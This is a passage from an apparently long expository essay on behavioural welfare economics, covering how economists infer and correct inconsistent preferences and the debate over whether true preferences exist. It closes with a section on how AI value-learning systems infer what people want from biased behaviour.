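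The *welfare-relevant domain*, *G*, is the set of choice situations that the economist accepts as evidence of what is good for the person. If *C*(*X*, *d*) is what she chooses, then

*x* is better than *y* if the person never chooses *y* in any choice situation in the set *G* where both are available.

In this case, Bernheim and Rangel say that she unambiguously chooses *x* over *y*. Suppose Mary is choosing between three plans, Bronze, Gold and Copper. Copper costs as much as Gold and covers less than Bronze. Before choosing, she reads one of two leaflets, one about premiums and the other about hospital bills.

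| Leaflet | Bronze or Gold | Bronze or Copper | Gold or Copper | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premiums | Bronze | Bronze | Gold | Bronze |
| Hospital bills | Gold | Bronze | Gold | Gold |

Mary never takes Copper when she can have one of the others, so Bronze and Gold are both better for her than Copper. Neither Bronze nor Gold ranks above the other, because she sometimes takes each when the other is available. Suppose an interviewer finds that the leaflet on hospital bills led her to believe, wrongly, that Bronze does not cover hospital stays. If the economist removes the second row from *G*, Mary always takes Bronze over Gold in the remaining rows, so Bronze is better for her. If the leaflet on premiums had misled her instead, Gold would have been better.

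The rule also works for people with circular preferences. Carlsmith's Francene prefers New York to San Francisco, San Francisco to Los Angeles, and Los Angeles to New York. Suppose she picks New York when all three are available. She then never picks San Francisco when New York is available, or Los Angeles when San Francisco is available, so the rule ranks New York above San Francisco and San Francisco above Los Angeles. But she picks Los Angeles over New York when they are the only options and New York when there are three, so the rule doesn't rank those two, and the resulting ranking is not circular. Bernheim and Rangel prove that the rule never produces a circular ranking. If each city in a circle were unambiguously better than the next, Francene could not choose any of them from the full list, but she has to choose one.

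For any choice inside *G*, their rule counts no other available option as better than the one taken. They prove that no other rule with this property ranks more options. Sometimes no available option counts as better than one the person didn't take, either. For example, someone may take strawberry jam whenever there is one other flavour and buy nothing when there are thirty. The rule then ranks neither strawberry nor buying nothing above the other, even though strawberry could be her favourite and thirty flavours may simply have overwhelmed her.

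This caution leaves many comparisons undecided. Take the beta-delta model of present bias from the previous section, with a *β* of 0.95 per day and a *δ* of 1, and a prize worth 100 units of enjoyment in 30 days. A woman who can commit herself today will refuse any immediate prize worth less than 95. Now suppose she cannot commit, and may take a smaller prize on any day before the thirtieth. On the last of those days, she takes anything above 95. The day before, she foresees this, so she compares a prize now with 95 tomorrow, and takes anything above about 90. By the same reasoning, today she takes anything above 0.95³⁰ · 100, or about 21. She therefore takes an immediate prize worth between 21 and 95 in one situation and refuses it in the other, so the rule does not rank it against the prize of 100. Bernheim and Rangel say that with numbers like these, the rule may help with short-term procrastination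 but not with retirement saving.

### Reasons for leaving choices out

Removing choices from *G* can add rankings of this kind but never eliminate them, so an economist who wants more definite results will be tempted to remove many choices. The main reason Bernheim and Rangel accept for removing a choice is that the person was wrong about her options. Suppose a man picks one option when he hears the alternatives described and another when part of the description is in writing. If the room was dark, we should go by the first choice. Bernheim and Rangel define a mistake as a choice made in a suspect situation that contradicts choices made in sound ones. American visitors to Britain who look left and step in front of a car make a mistake in this sense, since they do not want to be hit.

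They had applied the same reasoning to addiction in 2004. Repeated drug use, they argued, causes the brain's system for forecasting rewards to malfunction when the user sees things associated with the drug. Economists should therefore judge a user's welfare by choices made away from those cues, such as commitments made in advance. Zhu (2026), in *Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics*, is more cautious about such evidence. Brain data can distinguish between two explanations of the same choice if the explanations predict different signals. But no data can settle which standard of welfare to use, so the claim that the user's long-run aims are the ones that matter still needs a separate argument.

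The woman with the apple and the chocolate is a harder case because she isn't mistaken about either snack. Bernheim and Rangel say that her choices alone cannot show whether to disregard Monday's choice or Friday's. Asking her which should count doesn't help either, because she would be answering in advance, just as she would be if she decided to commit. Her answer would also be one more choice that could conflict with others.

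Counting how often a person makes each choice is no better a way to identify her preference. If she would choose the apple every day except Friday, the six choices do not show that the Friday choice is a mistake. An economist can change the count by defining more frames, and a rare frame may be the only one in which she sees her options clearly.

### Correcting answers with a model

Economists can also infer more rankings by assuming more about how people choose. Freer and Nosratabadi (2023), in *Revealed Preference Analysis Under Limited Attention*, call Bernheim and Rangel's measure coarse and study a model in which everyone has a consistent ranking but may overlook some options. In its usual form, the model is hardly more informative. It reveals no preferences for 63% of the people in one experiment, because they might have noticed only the option they chose. When Freer and Nosratabadi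 add the assumption that everyone notices at least two options, they recover an average of 9 of 45 possible comparisons per person, and the model fits the choices almost as well.

*Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use of Expected Utility* (Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker, 2001) goes further and alters the answers themselves. Its correction, mentioned earlier in connection with health surveys, is for analysts who advise on risky decisions. To measure how much a person values each outcome, these analysts may ask what guaranteed amount would be as good as a given gamble, or what probability would make a gamble as good as a given guaranteed outcome. Under expected utility theory, both questions should give the same values, but in practice they do not.

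Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed to describe how people really choose under risk, offers an explanation. People dislike losses more than they like equal gains, and they treat a probability *p* as if it were some other number, *w*(*p*). Tversky and Kahneman used the curve

*w*(*p*) = *p*^γ / (*p*^γ + (1 − *p*)^γ)^(1/γ)

and in 1992 estimated a γ of 0.61 for gains. Prelec, in *The Probability Weighting Function*, plots it beside several later estimates. It turns a probability of 1% into about 5.5%, and one of 50% into about 42%.

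Suppose a woman says that a 1% chance of $1,000 is worth $55 to her. An analyst who assumes expected utility writes

*u*(55) = 0.01 · *u*(1,000).

He has to conclude that extra dollars become more valuable to her as she gets more of them, and he will go on valuing the ticket at $55. Bleichrodt and colleagues would have him write

*u*(55) = 0.055 · *u*(1,000).

This fits someone who values every dollar equally. The analyst keeps that finding but uses the real probability, which gives the ticket a value of 0.01 · 1,000 = $10. The same steps would raise her valuation of a 50% chance of $1,000 from about $420 to $500.

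When Bleichrodt and colleagues tried the correction in an experiment, the two kinds of question no longer gave conflicting values. This is good evidence that the model describes how people answer, but much weaker evidence that the woman would accept $10 as the value of her ticket. She may enjoy a week of imagining what she would do with the money, and that enjoyment would count as an error under the model.

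The size of the correction is another weak point. Harrison and Swarthout (2016), in *Cumulative Prospect Theory in the Laboratory*, note that many researchers assume parameter values from earlier work. A man who values every dollar equally and weights 1% as exactly 1% needs no correction when he says the ticket is worth $10. An analyst who applies the average curve to him will conclude that he values later dollars much less than the first ones. With a standard power function, the analyst's corrected value for the ticket is below $1.

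### What can go wrong in a choice

Bernheim and Rangel's approach depends on knowing when someone was wrong about her options, and model-based correction depends on knowing which patterns are errors. In *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) examine how economists identify these errors. They call a choice *improvable* if a planner who had the same information, knew the person's aims and reasoned perfectly would have chosen differently. They avoid the word "mistake" because a shortcut can be sensible for someone who wants to save effort, even if it sometimes leads her to a worse option.

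In their account, a person tries to find the option *x* in *X* with the highest *u*(*F*), where *F* gives the probabilities of the consequences of *x*, and *u* stands for her aims. She can fail at three points:

- in characterisation, if she has the wrong idea of which options there are or what they lead to;
- in judgement, if she applies some standard other than *u*;
- in optimisation, if she understands everything and still does not find the best option, perhaps because she looked at only five plans out of forty.

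They argue that only failures of characterisation and optimisation can be proved. Take the claim that people drink too many sugary drinks because they give too little weight to their health. A researcher could prove a failure of characterisation by showing that people forget about their health when they buy the drinks, have false beliefs about the risks, or do not realise what living with diabetes is like. But if someone knows all the consequences and still thinks the drinks are worth it, no further facts could correct her. The same is true of the well-informed but furious person described earlier, so an economist who wants to discard his choice needs an ethical argument.

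### How economists look for failures

The most common method is to test whether people understand what they are choosing. In *Evaluating Deliberative Competence* (2022), Sandro Ambuehl, Bernheim and Annamaria Lusardi measured how far misunderstanding distorts what people will pay for an investment. They describe the same investment in two ways, one of which spares people the arithmetic. For example, $100 that grows at 7.2% a year for ten years is the same as $200 in ten years. Someone who forgets about compound interest will expect only $172 from the first description, so she may pay $60 for it but $70 for the second. The $10 gap is the distortion caused by her misunderstanding. Being too impatient would lower both prices but would not create a gap. In their experiment, two courses in personal finance looked equally good by the usual measures, such as scores on a test of financial knowledge,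 but only one reduced the average size of people's errors.

Economists also compare ordinary buyers with experts. In a 2015 study, Bart Bronnenberg and co-authors found that pharmacists bought the national brand of a headache remedy only 9% of the time, against 26% for the average shopper. The cheaper store brands contain the same drug, so many shoppers probably pay extra out of ignorance. The comparison works less well where experts may have different tastes from everyone else. A financial adviser who holds a lot of shares may know more than her clients, or she may mind risk less.

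Two newer methods could detect a wider range of failures. One is to ask people how confident they are in a choice and distrust choices made with little confidence. In 2025, Benjamin Enke, Thomas Graeber and Ryan Oprea relied partly on this method to conclude that a pattern much like present bias, in choices about money, is a mistake. The other method is to give people a similar task that has a right answer. If they deviate from the right answer in the same way that they deviated from the theory in the original task, the economist attributes both patterns to error.

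Bernheim and colleagues compared comprehension tests, confidence and matching tasks in experiments with more than 4,000 people and 74,000 decisions. In the main experiment, 999 Americans chose between bags of coloured tickets. One bag might pay $14 for certain, and the other $30 on half its tickets and nothing on the rest, for an average of $15. The certain amount was $1 below the gamble's average in half the problems and $1 above it in the other half, so someone who cared only about the average would have taken the certain amount 50% of the time. People took it 74% of the time. When the experimenters cut every chance of winning to a fifth of what it had been, people took the safer bag 15 percentage points less often, the same violation of expected utility as in the earlier choices between $10 and $13.50.

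To test understanding, the researchers had people fill in a table showing how likely each colour was and what it paid. To measure confidence, they asked for a rating from 0 to 100 and treated anything below 50 as suspect. Each test marked about 11% of the risky choices as suspect.

| | Took the certain amount | Drop when all chances were cut to a fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Table filled in correctly | 75% | 15 points |
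| Table filled in wrongly | 67% | 8 points |
| Confidence of 50 or more | 78% | 19 points |
| Confidence below 50 | 43% | −15 points |

Whichever test an economist used to remove the suspect choices, the remaining ones would show slightly more caution. If he used confidence, he would even conclude that the people who did not play safe were the ones who were mistaken.

The matching tasks supported the opposite conclusion. They used the same bags and numbers, except that every ticket in a bag paid the same amount, which people had to work out. In the example, the second bag would pay 0.5 × $30 = $15. With no risk involved, taking the smaller amount is plainly wrong. Yet people took the option that needed no calculation 64% of the time, when 50% would have been correct. They did so 14 percentage points less often in the version that matched the reduced chances. Oprea had found similar parallels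 in 2024 and concluded that theories built to explain such attitudes to risk should not guide policy.

### Why the tests disagree

Bernheim and colleagues could also use the tasks without risk to check the comprehension test, since they knew the right answers. People who had filled in the table correctly chose correctly 97% of the time, compared with 65% for the others. The test is informative, but it missed about a quarter of the wrong choices. Some people seem to have worked out the larger amount and then avoided it because they did not trust their arithmetic. The test may well miss more errors among gambles, where choosing correctly takes more than picking the larger of two numbers.

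People meant different things by low confidence. In a follow-up with 600 participants, the researchers listed eight possible reasons for it, with examples, and asked people to rate how well each explained their own doubts. For half of the risky choices, a top-rated reason was that the chosen option might turn out badly, which people can worry about even when they have chosen correctly. Reasons that do cast doubt on the decision, such as not having understood the options, were top-rated for only 22% of risky choices, compared with 52% in the tasks without risk. When the researchers used Enke and colleagues' more precise question about confidence, the 22% rose to 38%. People's explanations of their own doubts may be inaccurate, but the confidence ratings are also self-reports, so the same concern applies to them.

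The parallel between the two kinds of task mostly came from people who thought the tasks without risk were risky. People took the option that needed no calculation in 71% of the choices where the table showed this confusion and in 53% of the rest, which is close to the correct 50%. A red box reminding people there was no risk also weakened the pattern. People who mistake a sum for a gamble will treat it as they treat gambles, so their choices don't show whether they treat gambles sensibly.

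Oprea replied to similar criticism by arguing that people who fail comprehension questions may just be inattentive and take the same shortcuts everywhere. If so, those who passed should have been less cautious about real gambles, but Bernheim and colleagues found that they were, if anything, slightly more cautious. The results cover small bets in an online experiment, and the newer methods might do better elsewhere. For now, comprehension tests have the best support, and Bernheim and colleagues would accept the errors these tests miss. Economists can still find an error left in *G* by other means, but if they wrongly remove a sound choice, they may end up justifying a policy that overrules it.

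### A tax on soft drinks

Suppose a woman buys eight cans of a soft drink a week at $2 each. The government adds a tax of $1 a can, and she cuts down to seven. She pays $7 a week in tax, which the government returns to her as a fixed payment, so the effect on her depends only on the eighth can. The tax has made her worse off if that can was worth more to her than the $2 it cost, and better off if it was worth less.

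At the shop, she would have paid up to $2.50 for that can. When she plans her shopping the day before, she values it at only $1.50. After reading a label that corrects her beliefs about its sugar content, she would pay no more than $1 at either time.

| Choices the economist keeps | Value of the eighth can | Effect of the tax per week |
|---|---|---|
| At the shop, without the label | $2.50 | $0.50 loss |
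| In advance, without the label | $1.50 | $0.50 gain |
| Both of these | $1.50 to $2.50 | no ranking |
| Only those made after reading the label | $1.00 | $1.00 gain |

Bernheim and Rangel's method expresses the third row as compensation. With the tax, the woman would be unambiguously better off if she received more than $7.50 a week and unambiguously worse off if she received less than $6.50. Her $7 falls in between. Her purchases are the same in every row, so sales figures could not show which estimate is right.

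The last row has the strongest justification, because the economist can show that she was wrong about the sugar. Choosing between the first two rows requires judging whether her plan or her purchase should count. The economist should report both figures, so that readers can see how much of the benefit depends on that choice.

Judgments about defaults depend even more on which choices the economist sets aside, because a new default changes only the frame, whereas the tax changes what she pays. Bernheim and Rangel show that if an economist keeps every choice, a change of frame alone can never count as an unambiguous gain or loss. An official who says that automatic enrolment makes workers better off must therefore have set aside some of their choices, perhaps those of people who stayed out of the plan because they never got round to filling in the form. The official needs evidence that this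 is why they stayed out.

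## The dispute over whether true preferences exist beneath choices

An official who disregards workers' failure to fill in the form assumes that they wanted to join the savings plan all along. That is plausible when only paperwork stood in the way, but it is harder to say what people really want when they understand their options and still choose inconsistently. In a 1990 experiment by Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Thaler, some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money, and their median valuation of the mug was $3.12. Other students were given the mug first and then said at what prices they would sell it back. Their median was $7.12. Students in both groups would leave with either a mug or money, so it is hard to see a good reason for one group to value the mug at more than twice as much, but we still can't tell whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low.

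Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that the question of what someone would want under idealised conditions may have no answer. They criticise *preference purification*, Hausman's term for treating inconsistent choices as mistakes and reconstructing the preferences the person would have acted on without those mistakes.

### The argument against purification

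Their argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Economists purify preferences when people's choices depend on something that seems irrelevant to their interests, such as which dish stands at the front of a cafeteria counter.
2. They judge what is good for a customer by what she would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited reasoning power and complete self-control.
3. They present these corrected choices as her own judgement, not as an outside standard such as health.
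4. The corrected choices must not depend on how the counter is arranged, or they could not show which arrangement is better for her.
5. Economists must therefore assume that she has a capacity to reason her way to preferences that do not depend on context, and that her ordinary psychology gets in its way. Infante and colleagues call this capacity the *inner rational agent*.
6. But psychologists can explain her choices without any such capacity, economists have not described how it would work, and correct reasoning may leave some options unranked.
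7. So there is no general reason to think that these hidden preferences exist, and choices that vary with context need not be mistakes.

The dish at the front of the counter attracts the customer's attention, so she gives more weight to its good points. The same explanation covers her choice after the cooks rearrange the counter, and calling either choice an error adds nothing to it. An economist might identify the inner agent with "System 2", the slow, reflective thinking that Kahneman contrasts with fast, automatic thinking. Infante and colleagues reply that reflective thinking evolved later and mostly supports the automatic kind, so nobody should assume that it can produce a consistent set of preferences by itself.

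To show how reasoning could leave options unranked, they imagine a customer called Joe, who takes cake or fruit depending on which is more prominent. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who is like Joe but has Einstein's intelligence, Gandhi's self-control and a memory containing everything ever published. He knows exactly how much the fruit would improve his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but he has no formula for weighing health against enjoyment. He also feels the same pull as Joe towards the more prominent option. If his reasoning doesn't settle which option is better, he breaks no rule of reasoning by following that pull.

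If a rational person had to rank everything, SuperReasoner would need to fill the gap arbitrarily, and the cafeteria's director would learn nothing about Joe from the resulting ranking.

The example assumes that the value of cake relative to fruit is undetermined, so it shows only that this could happen, not how often it does. Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. For instance, households that buy identical electricity on a more expensive tariff surely want to pay less. They conclude that economists should not assume a hidden preference exists, which still allows someone to find evidence of one in a particular case.

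### How Savage corrected himself

Savage's reversal of his own preference, mentioned earlier, looks like a clear case of finding a true preference by reflection. He had preferred $500,000 for certain (Gamble 1) to a 10% chance of $2.5 million, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing (Gamble 2). But he had also preferred a 10% chance of $2.5 million (Gamble 4) to an 11% chance of $500,000 (Gamble 3). No set of values for the prizes fits both choices. Savage then imagined drawing one of a hundred numbered tickets:

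| Ticket | Gamble 1 | Gamble 2 | Gamble 3 | Gamble 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500,000 | nothing | $500,000 | nothing |
| 2–11 | $500,000 | $2.5 million | $500,000 | $2.5 million |
| 12–100 | $500,000 | $500,000 | nothing | nothing |

The gambles in each pair differ only on tickets 1 to 11, where both pairs offer the same prizes. So Savage asked himself whether he would give up $500,000 for a 10-to-1 chance of $2.5 million. He found that he would not, and switched from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3.

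Infante and colleagues point out that Savage started with two conflicting choices, added a third, and used it to settle the conflict because he felt surest about it. They see nothing wrong with that, but they see no reason to think it was the only correct way to resolve the conflict.

They are more critical of Bleichrodt and colleagues' statistical correction, which would attribute the conflict to misweighted probabilities. On Tversky and Kahneman's curve, raising a 99% chance to certainty adds almost 9 percentage points of weight, while raising a 10% chance to 11% adds less than 1. The curve describes the choices well, but people who choose as if they had a false belief about the probabilities don't actually have one. They have just read that the chance of getting nothing is 1%, and would say so if asked.

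Infante and colleagues do not object to adjusting people's answers to fit a simple model. An economist mapping unemployment likewise has to assign a single home to someone who has two, and does so without claiming to have discovered where he really lives. Bleichrodt and colleagues similarly concede in places that the existence of true underlying preferences is controversial.

### Hausman's reply

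Hausman denied that purifying preferences requires an inner agent. Suppose Joe cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. According to Hausman, these ordinary facts show that health and appearance matter more to Joe than sweets do, so we can say he prefers fruit.

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in 'On the Econ within', answered by adding details to Joe's story. Joe also thinks that small pleasures matter and that people can be too strict about their resolutions. When he sees his waistline in the mirror, he regrets eating the cake. But if he had reached the cafeteria with too little money for cake, he might have regretted having to eat the fruit. Asking Joe which mood represents his true self does not help, because his answer may also depend on where he is when we ask.

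This answer succeeds against the case as Hausman described it. Joe's regret is evidence of what he cares about, but it favours the fruit only if we have some reason to trust his view in front of the mirror over his view at the counter. Hausman's reply would work better for a man who wishes, even as he reaches for the cake, that someone would take it away, because that man would favour the fruit both at the counter and at the mirror.

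Hausman also suggested eliciting preferences in conditions that present the options without bias, but it is hard to say which conditions those are. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported in 1971 that many people choose a likely small prize over an unlikely large one, yet put a higher price on the unlikely one. Someone might choose a 90% chance of $10 over a 10% chance of $90, then ask for more money to part with the second bet than the first. Choosing and pricing both seem to be fair ways to find out what someone prefers, but they can rank the same two bets in opposite orders.

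Hausman has since moved towards his critics. By 2022, he held that people's purified preferences cannot serve as the standard for judging nudges. Thoma (2023) notes in *Reply to Hausman* that Hausman concedes that the constraints of decision theory are idealisations.

*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification without an inner agent by distinguishing two kinds of rationality. Procedural rationality concerns how a person reasons, and structural rationality concerns whether her attitudes fit together. An economist who relies on structural rationality can measure someone's preferences against a standard of coherence without claiming that any process inside her would have met that standard. This answers the complaint about psychology but leaves the problem of choosing among several coherent sets of preferences, as with Francene's holidays.

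### Bernheim's reply

Bernheim gives up much more than Hausman did. By 2016, he had come to regard "true preferences" as fictions. He writes that at a given moment he may be worried about money, pleased by a good wine and irritated by a mosquito bite, without any overall sense of how well he is doing. He adds these feelings up only when he has to make a choice or answer a question, and the weights he uses may depend on the context.

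Bernheim therefore rejects the requirement that the choices left after correction must agree (step 4). If someone would pay $3 for an object in one sound situation and $5 in another, he concludes that owning it is worth between $3 and $5 to her, and he does not try to narrow the range further. For someone who gave both valuations in the mug experiment, the range would be $3.12 to $7.12.

He still removes some choices, but only those that rest on a misunderstanding. In his example, Norma likes bananas more than apples and apples more than pears. She picks a yellow box over a red one because she misremembers that the yellow box contains bananas. It actually contains pears, and the red box contains apples. Her *direct* judgement about fruit is sound, but she would correct her *indirect* judgement about the boxes if she looked inside.

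Sugden, in *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, accepts that Bernheim's way of handling inconsistent choices does not need an inner rational agent. He also accepts the verdict on Norma's boxes, but he objects to removing choices in harder cases. In one such case, described earlier, a person who misunderstands compound interest pays less for an investment when she knows its rate of return than when she knows its final payout. Ambuehl, Bernheim and Lusardi treat the higher price as correct. Sugden replies that a rate of return and a final payout are like two languages for describing one investment, and neither is more correct. He doubts that a person with no training in finance forms any belief about the payout, and if she forms none, there is no false belief to correct.

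Bernheim has suggested a way to test whether people themselves care about the final payout or the economist has imposed that standard on them. Someone who has read only the rate of return may be willing to pay to learn the payout, while someone who knows the payout may pay nothing to learn the rate. If people behave this way, they themselves treat the payout as what matters. Many people would probably also name too low a payout if asked, which is a false belief. Bernheim's reply therefore works where the economist can identify a false belief or a fact that the person wants to know. It does not help with Joe, who has no false belief about cake or fruit.

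### Thoma's reply

The philosopher Johanna Thoma asks whether economists can correct people's choices without paternalistically replacing a person's view of her own interests with someone else's. Thoma agrees with Infante and colleagues that economists cannot do this by assigning everyone a complete ranking. But she rejects the assumption that the standard must consist of preferences between the options (step 2). People have more basic desires about *features* of the options, such as how healthy, tasty or cheap they are. A choice is a mistake if it serves those desires badly, and if the desires are too vague to decide between two options, neither is better. On this reading, she thinks, the Bernheim and Rangel method withstands the criticism.

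Sugden answers that what matters to a person may depend on context as much as her choice of snack does. He cites Kahneman's remark that people overrate the importance of anything while they are thinking about it.

He is probably right about this, but it does less damage than he suggests. Suppose the fruit scores 8 for health and 4 for taste, the cake scores 2 and 9, and Joe gives health a weight *w* and taste a weight 1 − *w*. The fruit is better for him when

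8*w* + 4(1 − *w*) > 2*w* + 9(1 − *w*),

which is true when *w* is above 5/11, or about 0.45. If his surroundings move *w* between 0.5 and 0.7, the fruit is better in every context, even though the importance of health to him varies a lot. If they move it between 0.3 and 0.6, neither option is better overall. And an option that is worse in both respects stays worse whatever the weights are. Thoma's reply therefore works for dearer electricity and gives no verdict on Joe's lunch, which is what she intends. It would fail if context could make Joe stop caring about health altogether, or start wanting to be ill.

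### Standards that do not need hidden preferences

Sugden proposes that economists stop asking which item is better for someone. By his *opportunity criterion*, a person is better placed when she has more options, however inconsistently she chooses among them. He compares having more options to having a larger pension, which a thirty-year-old has reason to want without knowing whether she will eventually spend it on a world cruise, care or a home for stray dogs. Sugden addresses his advice to citizens thinking about what they want from markets and governments, not to a planner who looks after them.

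By this criterion, Thaler's dinner guests were worse off when he took away the cashews, because they had fewer options, even though they thanked him. The economist Christian Schubert raised a related objection, that people may want to limit their future options in order to develop as they wish. Sugden replied in *Opportunity and Preference Learning* that such wishes are less common than Schubert suggests, though he has since admitted that his doubts about self-control problems were perhaps too casual. *Digital Addiction* provides evidence for Schubert, since some participants set and kept limits on their own phone use. Sugden could reply that the limits were themselves an extra option, but using them leaves a person with fewer options later.

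*Taking psychology seriously* calls the criterion a step in the right direction but insufficient, because it makes too little use of what psychologists know about people's sense of agency. Sugden answered a similar criticism by arguing that people can use their options to pursue agency, for instance by taking a more interesting job at lower pay.

Sugden gives up judging what people do with their options. He cannot say whether automatic enrolment helps workers, since they can join or stay out under either default. He would support correcting an error if the people who make it acknowledge it. For example, most consumers would probably admit that they skip the small print in insurance contracts, so a regulator could make the important clauses more prominent. Sunstein supports rules that force manufacturers to build more fuel-efficient cars, arguing that buyers neglect running costs, but Sugden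 asks whether the buyers themselves think they do.

In *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008), the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer keep closer to standard practice. They argue that the evidence for economic models consists of choices, and that a change improves someone's welfare if she would choose it. Zhu cites them when warning that brain images can make a disputed judgement about welfare look like a scientific fact. Their position avoids speculation about hidden preferences, but an economist who adopts it cannot tell someone that she would be better off with something she would refuse. It also doesn't settle whether a change would benefit her if she would accept it on Monday and refuse it on Friday.

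Measuring happiness directly, as others propose, has the same problem, because people asked how satisfied they are with their lives give more weight to whatever is on their minds. Bernheim similarly says that he has to work out his own well-being afresh each time someone asks. Relying on a measure of happiness also means overruling people who knowingly want something else. Freud, for example, refused strong painkillers so that he could think clearly, and might not have cared that he would score badly on comfort.

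Another alternative is to look at people's *capabilities*, meaning what they are able to do and be. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, defines value as a lasting contribution to the capabilities of people and communities to flourish. This standard can count against a firm that satisfies wants it created itself, which a standard based on preferences cannot easily do. But somebody has to decide which capabilities count and how much of each is enough, and that decision may rule out trades a person would happily make, such as some health for more cake.

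### Preferences that people build when asked

Slovic and Lichtenstein concluded more broadly from their experiments with bets that people often construct a preference when someone asks for it. In 1991, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff contrasted two views of what an interviewer finds. In the first, people already have opinions about most things and only need to report them. In the second, they have ready answers only to familiar questions and must work out the rest from a few basic values. The second view fits much of the evidence, including the mug experiments, but familiarity does not always make preferences stable. The office workers in Read and van Leeuwen's experiment knew apples and chocolate bars well, yet their plans still depended on whether they had just had lunch.

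Even if people build their preferences when they choose, some ways of building them can be better than others. A jury has no verdict before it deliberates, but its verdict is worse if half the jurors were asleep or a witness lied. Similarly, Norma may build her preference between the boxes on the spot, but she builds it badly if she is wrong about what is inside them. Bernheim accepts that people build preferences this way but rejects the claim that no way of building them is better than another.

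Sugden's case is strongest where two methods both seem sound but give different answers. Two attentive juries may reach different verdicts on the same evidence, and a person may choose one bet but put a higher price on the other without making any identifiable mistake. The same problem arises with Carlsmith's equally good idealisations and with machines that infer what people want.

### What evidence could settle

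An experimenter could test whether several procedures that both sides consider good lead the same person to the same answer. She might ask people to choose between two medical treatments after a discussion, after writing down the case for each, and after a week's delay. People would need to go through the procedures in random order, weeks apart, so that they do not just repeat their earlier answers. She should also repeat each procedure, because people give different answers to the same question even when the procedure stays the same.

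Suppose everyone has a fixed preference between the two treatments, and the discussion leads people to the wrong one with probability *e*₁ and the writing with probability *e*₂. If the errors are independent, a person gives the same answer in two discussions with probability

(1 − *e*₁)² + *e*₁²,

and the same answer after a discussion and after writing with probability

(1 − *e*₁)(1 − *e*₂) + *e*₁*e*₂.

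If discussion has an error rate of 5% and writing has one of 15%, about 91% of people would give the same answer in two discussions, 75% in two writing sessions, and 82% in one of each. If the experimenter finds only 60% agreement between a discussion and a writing session, the procedures are probably leading people to different answers, as Sugden would expect. A figure near 82% would favour those who think there is a true preference to recover. Benjamin and colleagues' students went through the same procedure twice, so their answers do not show what a different procedure would have produced.

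Even high agreement between procedures would not prove that the preference existed before anyone asked, since people may build the same answer each time from the same basic values. That difference would hardly matter to an adviser. A bias shared by all the procedures would matter more, for instance if each one made people think about their health. The experimenter should therefore include procedures that are likely to bias answers in opposite directions.

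She could describe the mirror to Joe at the counter and the taste of the cake to him at the mirror. If he then picks the fruit in both places, Hausman was right about him, and the cake was a lapse. If he still wants cake at the counter and fruit at the mirror, an economist has no basis for calling either choice a mistake.

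## How AI value learning infers and extrapolates preferences

A researcher can question Joe at the counter and again at the mirror, but an AI system that recommends food or films often has only a record of what he chose. *Value learning* means having such a system infer what people want from their behaviour, judgements or statements. The usual starting point is to assume that people mostly choose what they want and sometimes slip at random. The probability that someone chooses option *c* is then proportional to

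exp(*α* · *U*(*c*)),

where *U*(*c*) is the value she puts on the option and *α* is how reliably she picks what she values most. If Joe values cake at 1 and fruit at 0, and his *α* is 2, he takes the cake about 88% of the time. A system that watches him for long enough can work backwards from the 88% and conclude that he prefers cake.

This goes wrong when people's mistakes are not random. If someone smokes every day but always wishes she could stop, the AI will infer that she is content to smoke.

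### A walk past the doughnut shop

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) build systematic errors into their model of how people choose. They imagine Alice looking for lunch in a small town with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut chain. She sets off on the shortest route to the café, but it passes one of the doughnut shops and she goes in. A consistent preference doesn't explain this, because she would have gone to the other branch, which was closer, if she had wanted a doughnut all along, and kept walking if she wanted lunch at the café.

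Present bias can explain Alice's route. Evans and colleagues use hyperbolic discounting, which is related to the beta-delta model. Anything *d* steps away counts for 1/(1 + *kd*) of its full value. Suppose Alice's *k* is 1. A doughnut gives her 10 units of enjoyment and takes away 6 one step later, while the café gives her 4 units and then another 6.

| Where she is | Option | Steps away | Value to her now |
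|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | Nearer doughnut shop | 7 | 10/8 − 6/9 ≈ 0.58 |
| At the start | Café by the shortest route | 10 | 4/11 + 6/12 ≈ 0.86 |
| At the start | Café by a longer route | 14 | 4/15 + 6/16 ≈ 0.64 |
| Near the second doughnut shop | Doughnut | 1 | 10/2 − 6/3 = 3 |
| Near the second doughnut shop | Café | 3 | 4/4 + 6/5 = 2.2 |

Alice is naive, so she sets out for the café expecting to get there. Beth has the same tastes but foresees that she would give in at the second doughnut shop, so she takes the longer route. She still prefers this to going straight to the nearer doughnut shop.

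A system that sees only the route has to reverse this reasoning. It considers many possible walkers who differ in tastes, beliefs, impatience, foresight and randomness. It works out how likely each would be to take that route, then updates the probability that it is watching each one. From Alice's walk it concludes that she either acts very randomly or is naive about temptation. If she is naive, she must like the café more than doughnuts, but not so much more that she could walk past the doughnut shop. Another possible explanation for Beth's detour is that she was heading for the noodle shop and did not know it was closed.

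In one test, the system observed a walker get doughnuts twice and go to the café once, by the longer route. A model that assumes no present bias would infer that the walker prefers doughnuts and took the detour by accident. Evans and colleagues' model gave a 59% probability that the walker prefers the café. Of 50 people who saw the same three walks, 54% also thought the walker prefers the café, which is too close to half to show a clear majority. In another experiment, 120 people learned that the walker knew the town and had gone to the café before, and they rated temptation as the best explanation of a walk like Alice's. Other people, who weren't told this, tended to suggest a false belief or a taste for one particular shop.

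So the system interprets behaviour roughly as onlookers do. It is harder to say whether it is right about Alice, because she is imaginary and can't be asked. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the field needs a better standard than other people's guesses. They also treat the undiscounted values, 10 units for the café and 4 for a doughnut, as what Alice really wants. This follows the economists' habit of favouring long-run preferences, but nothing in her route supports it.

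### Opposite wants, identical behaviour

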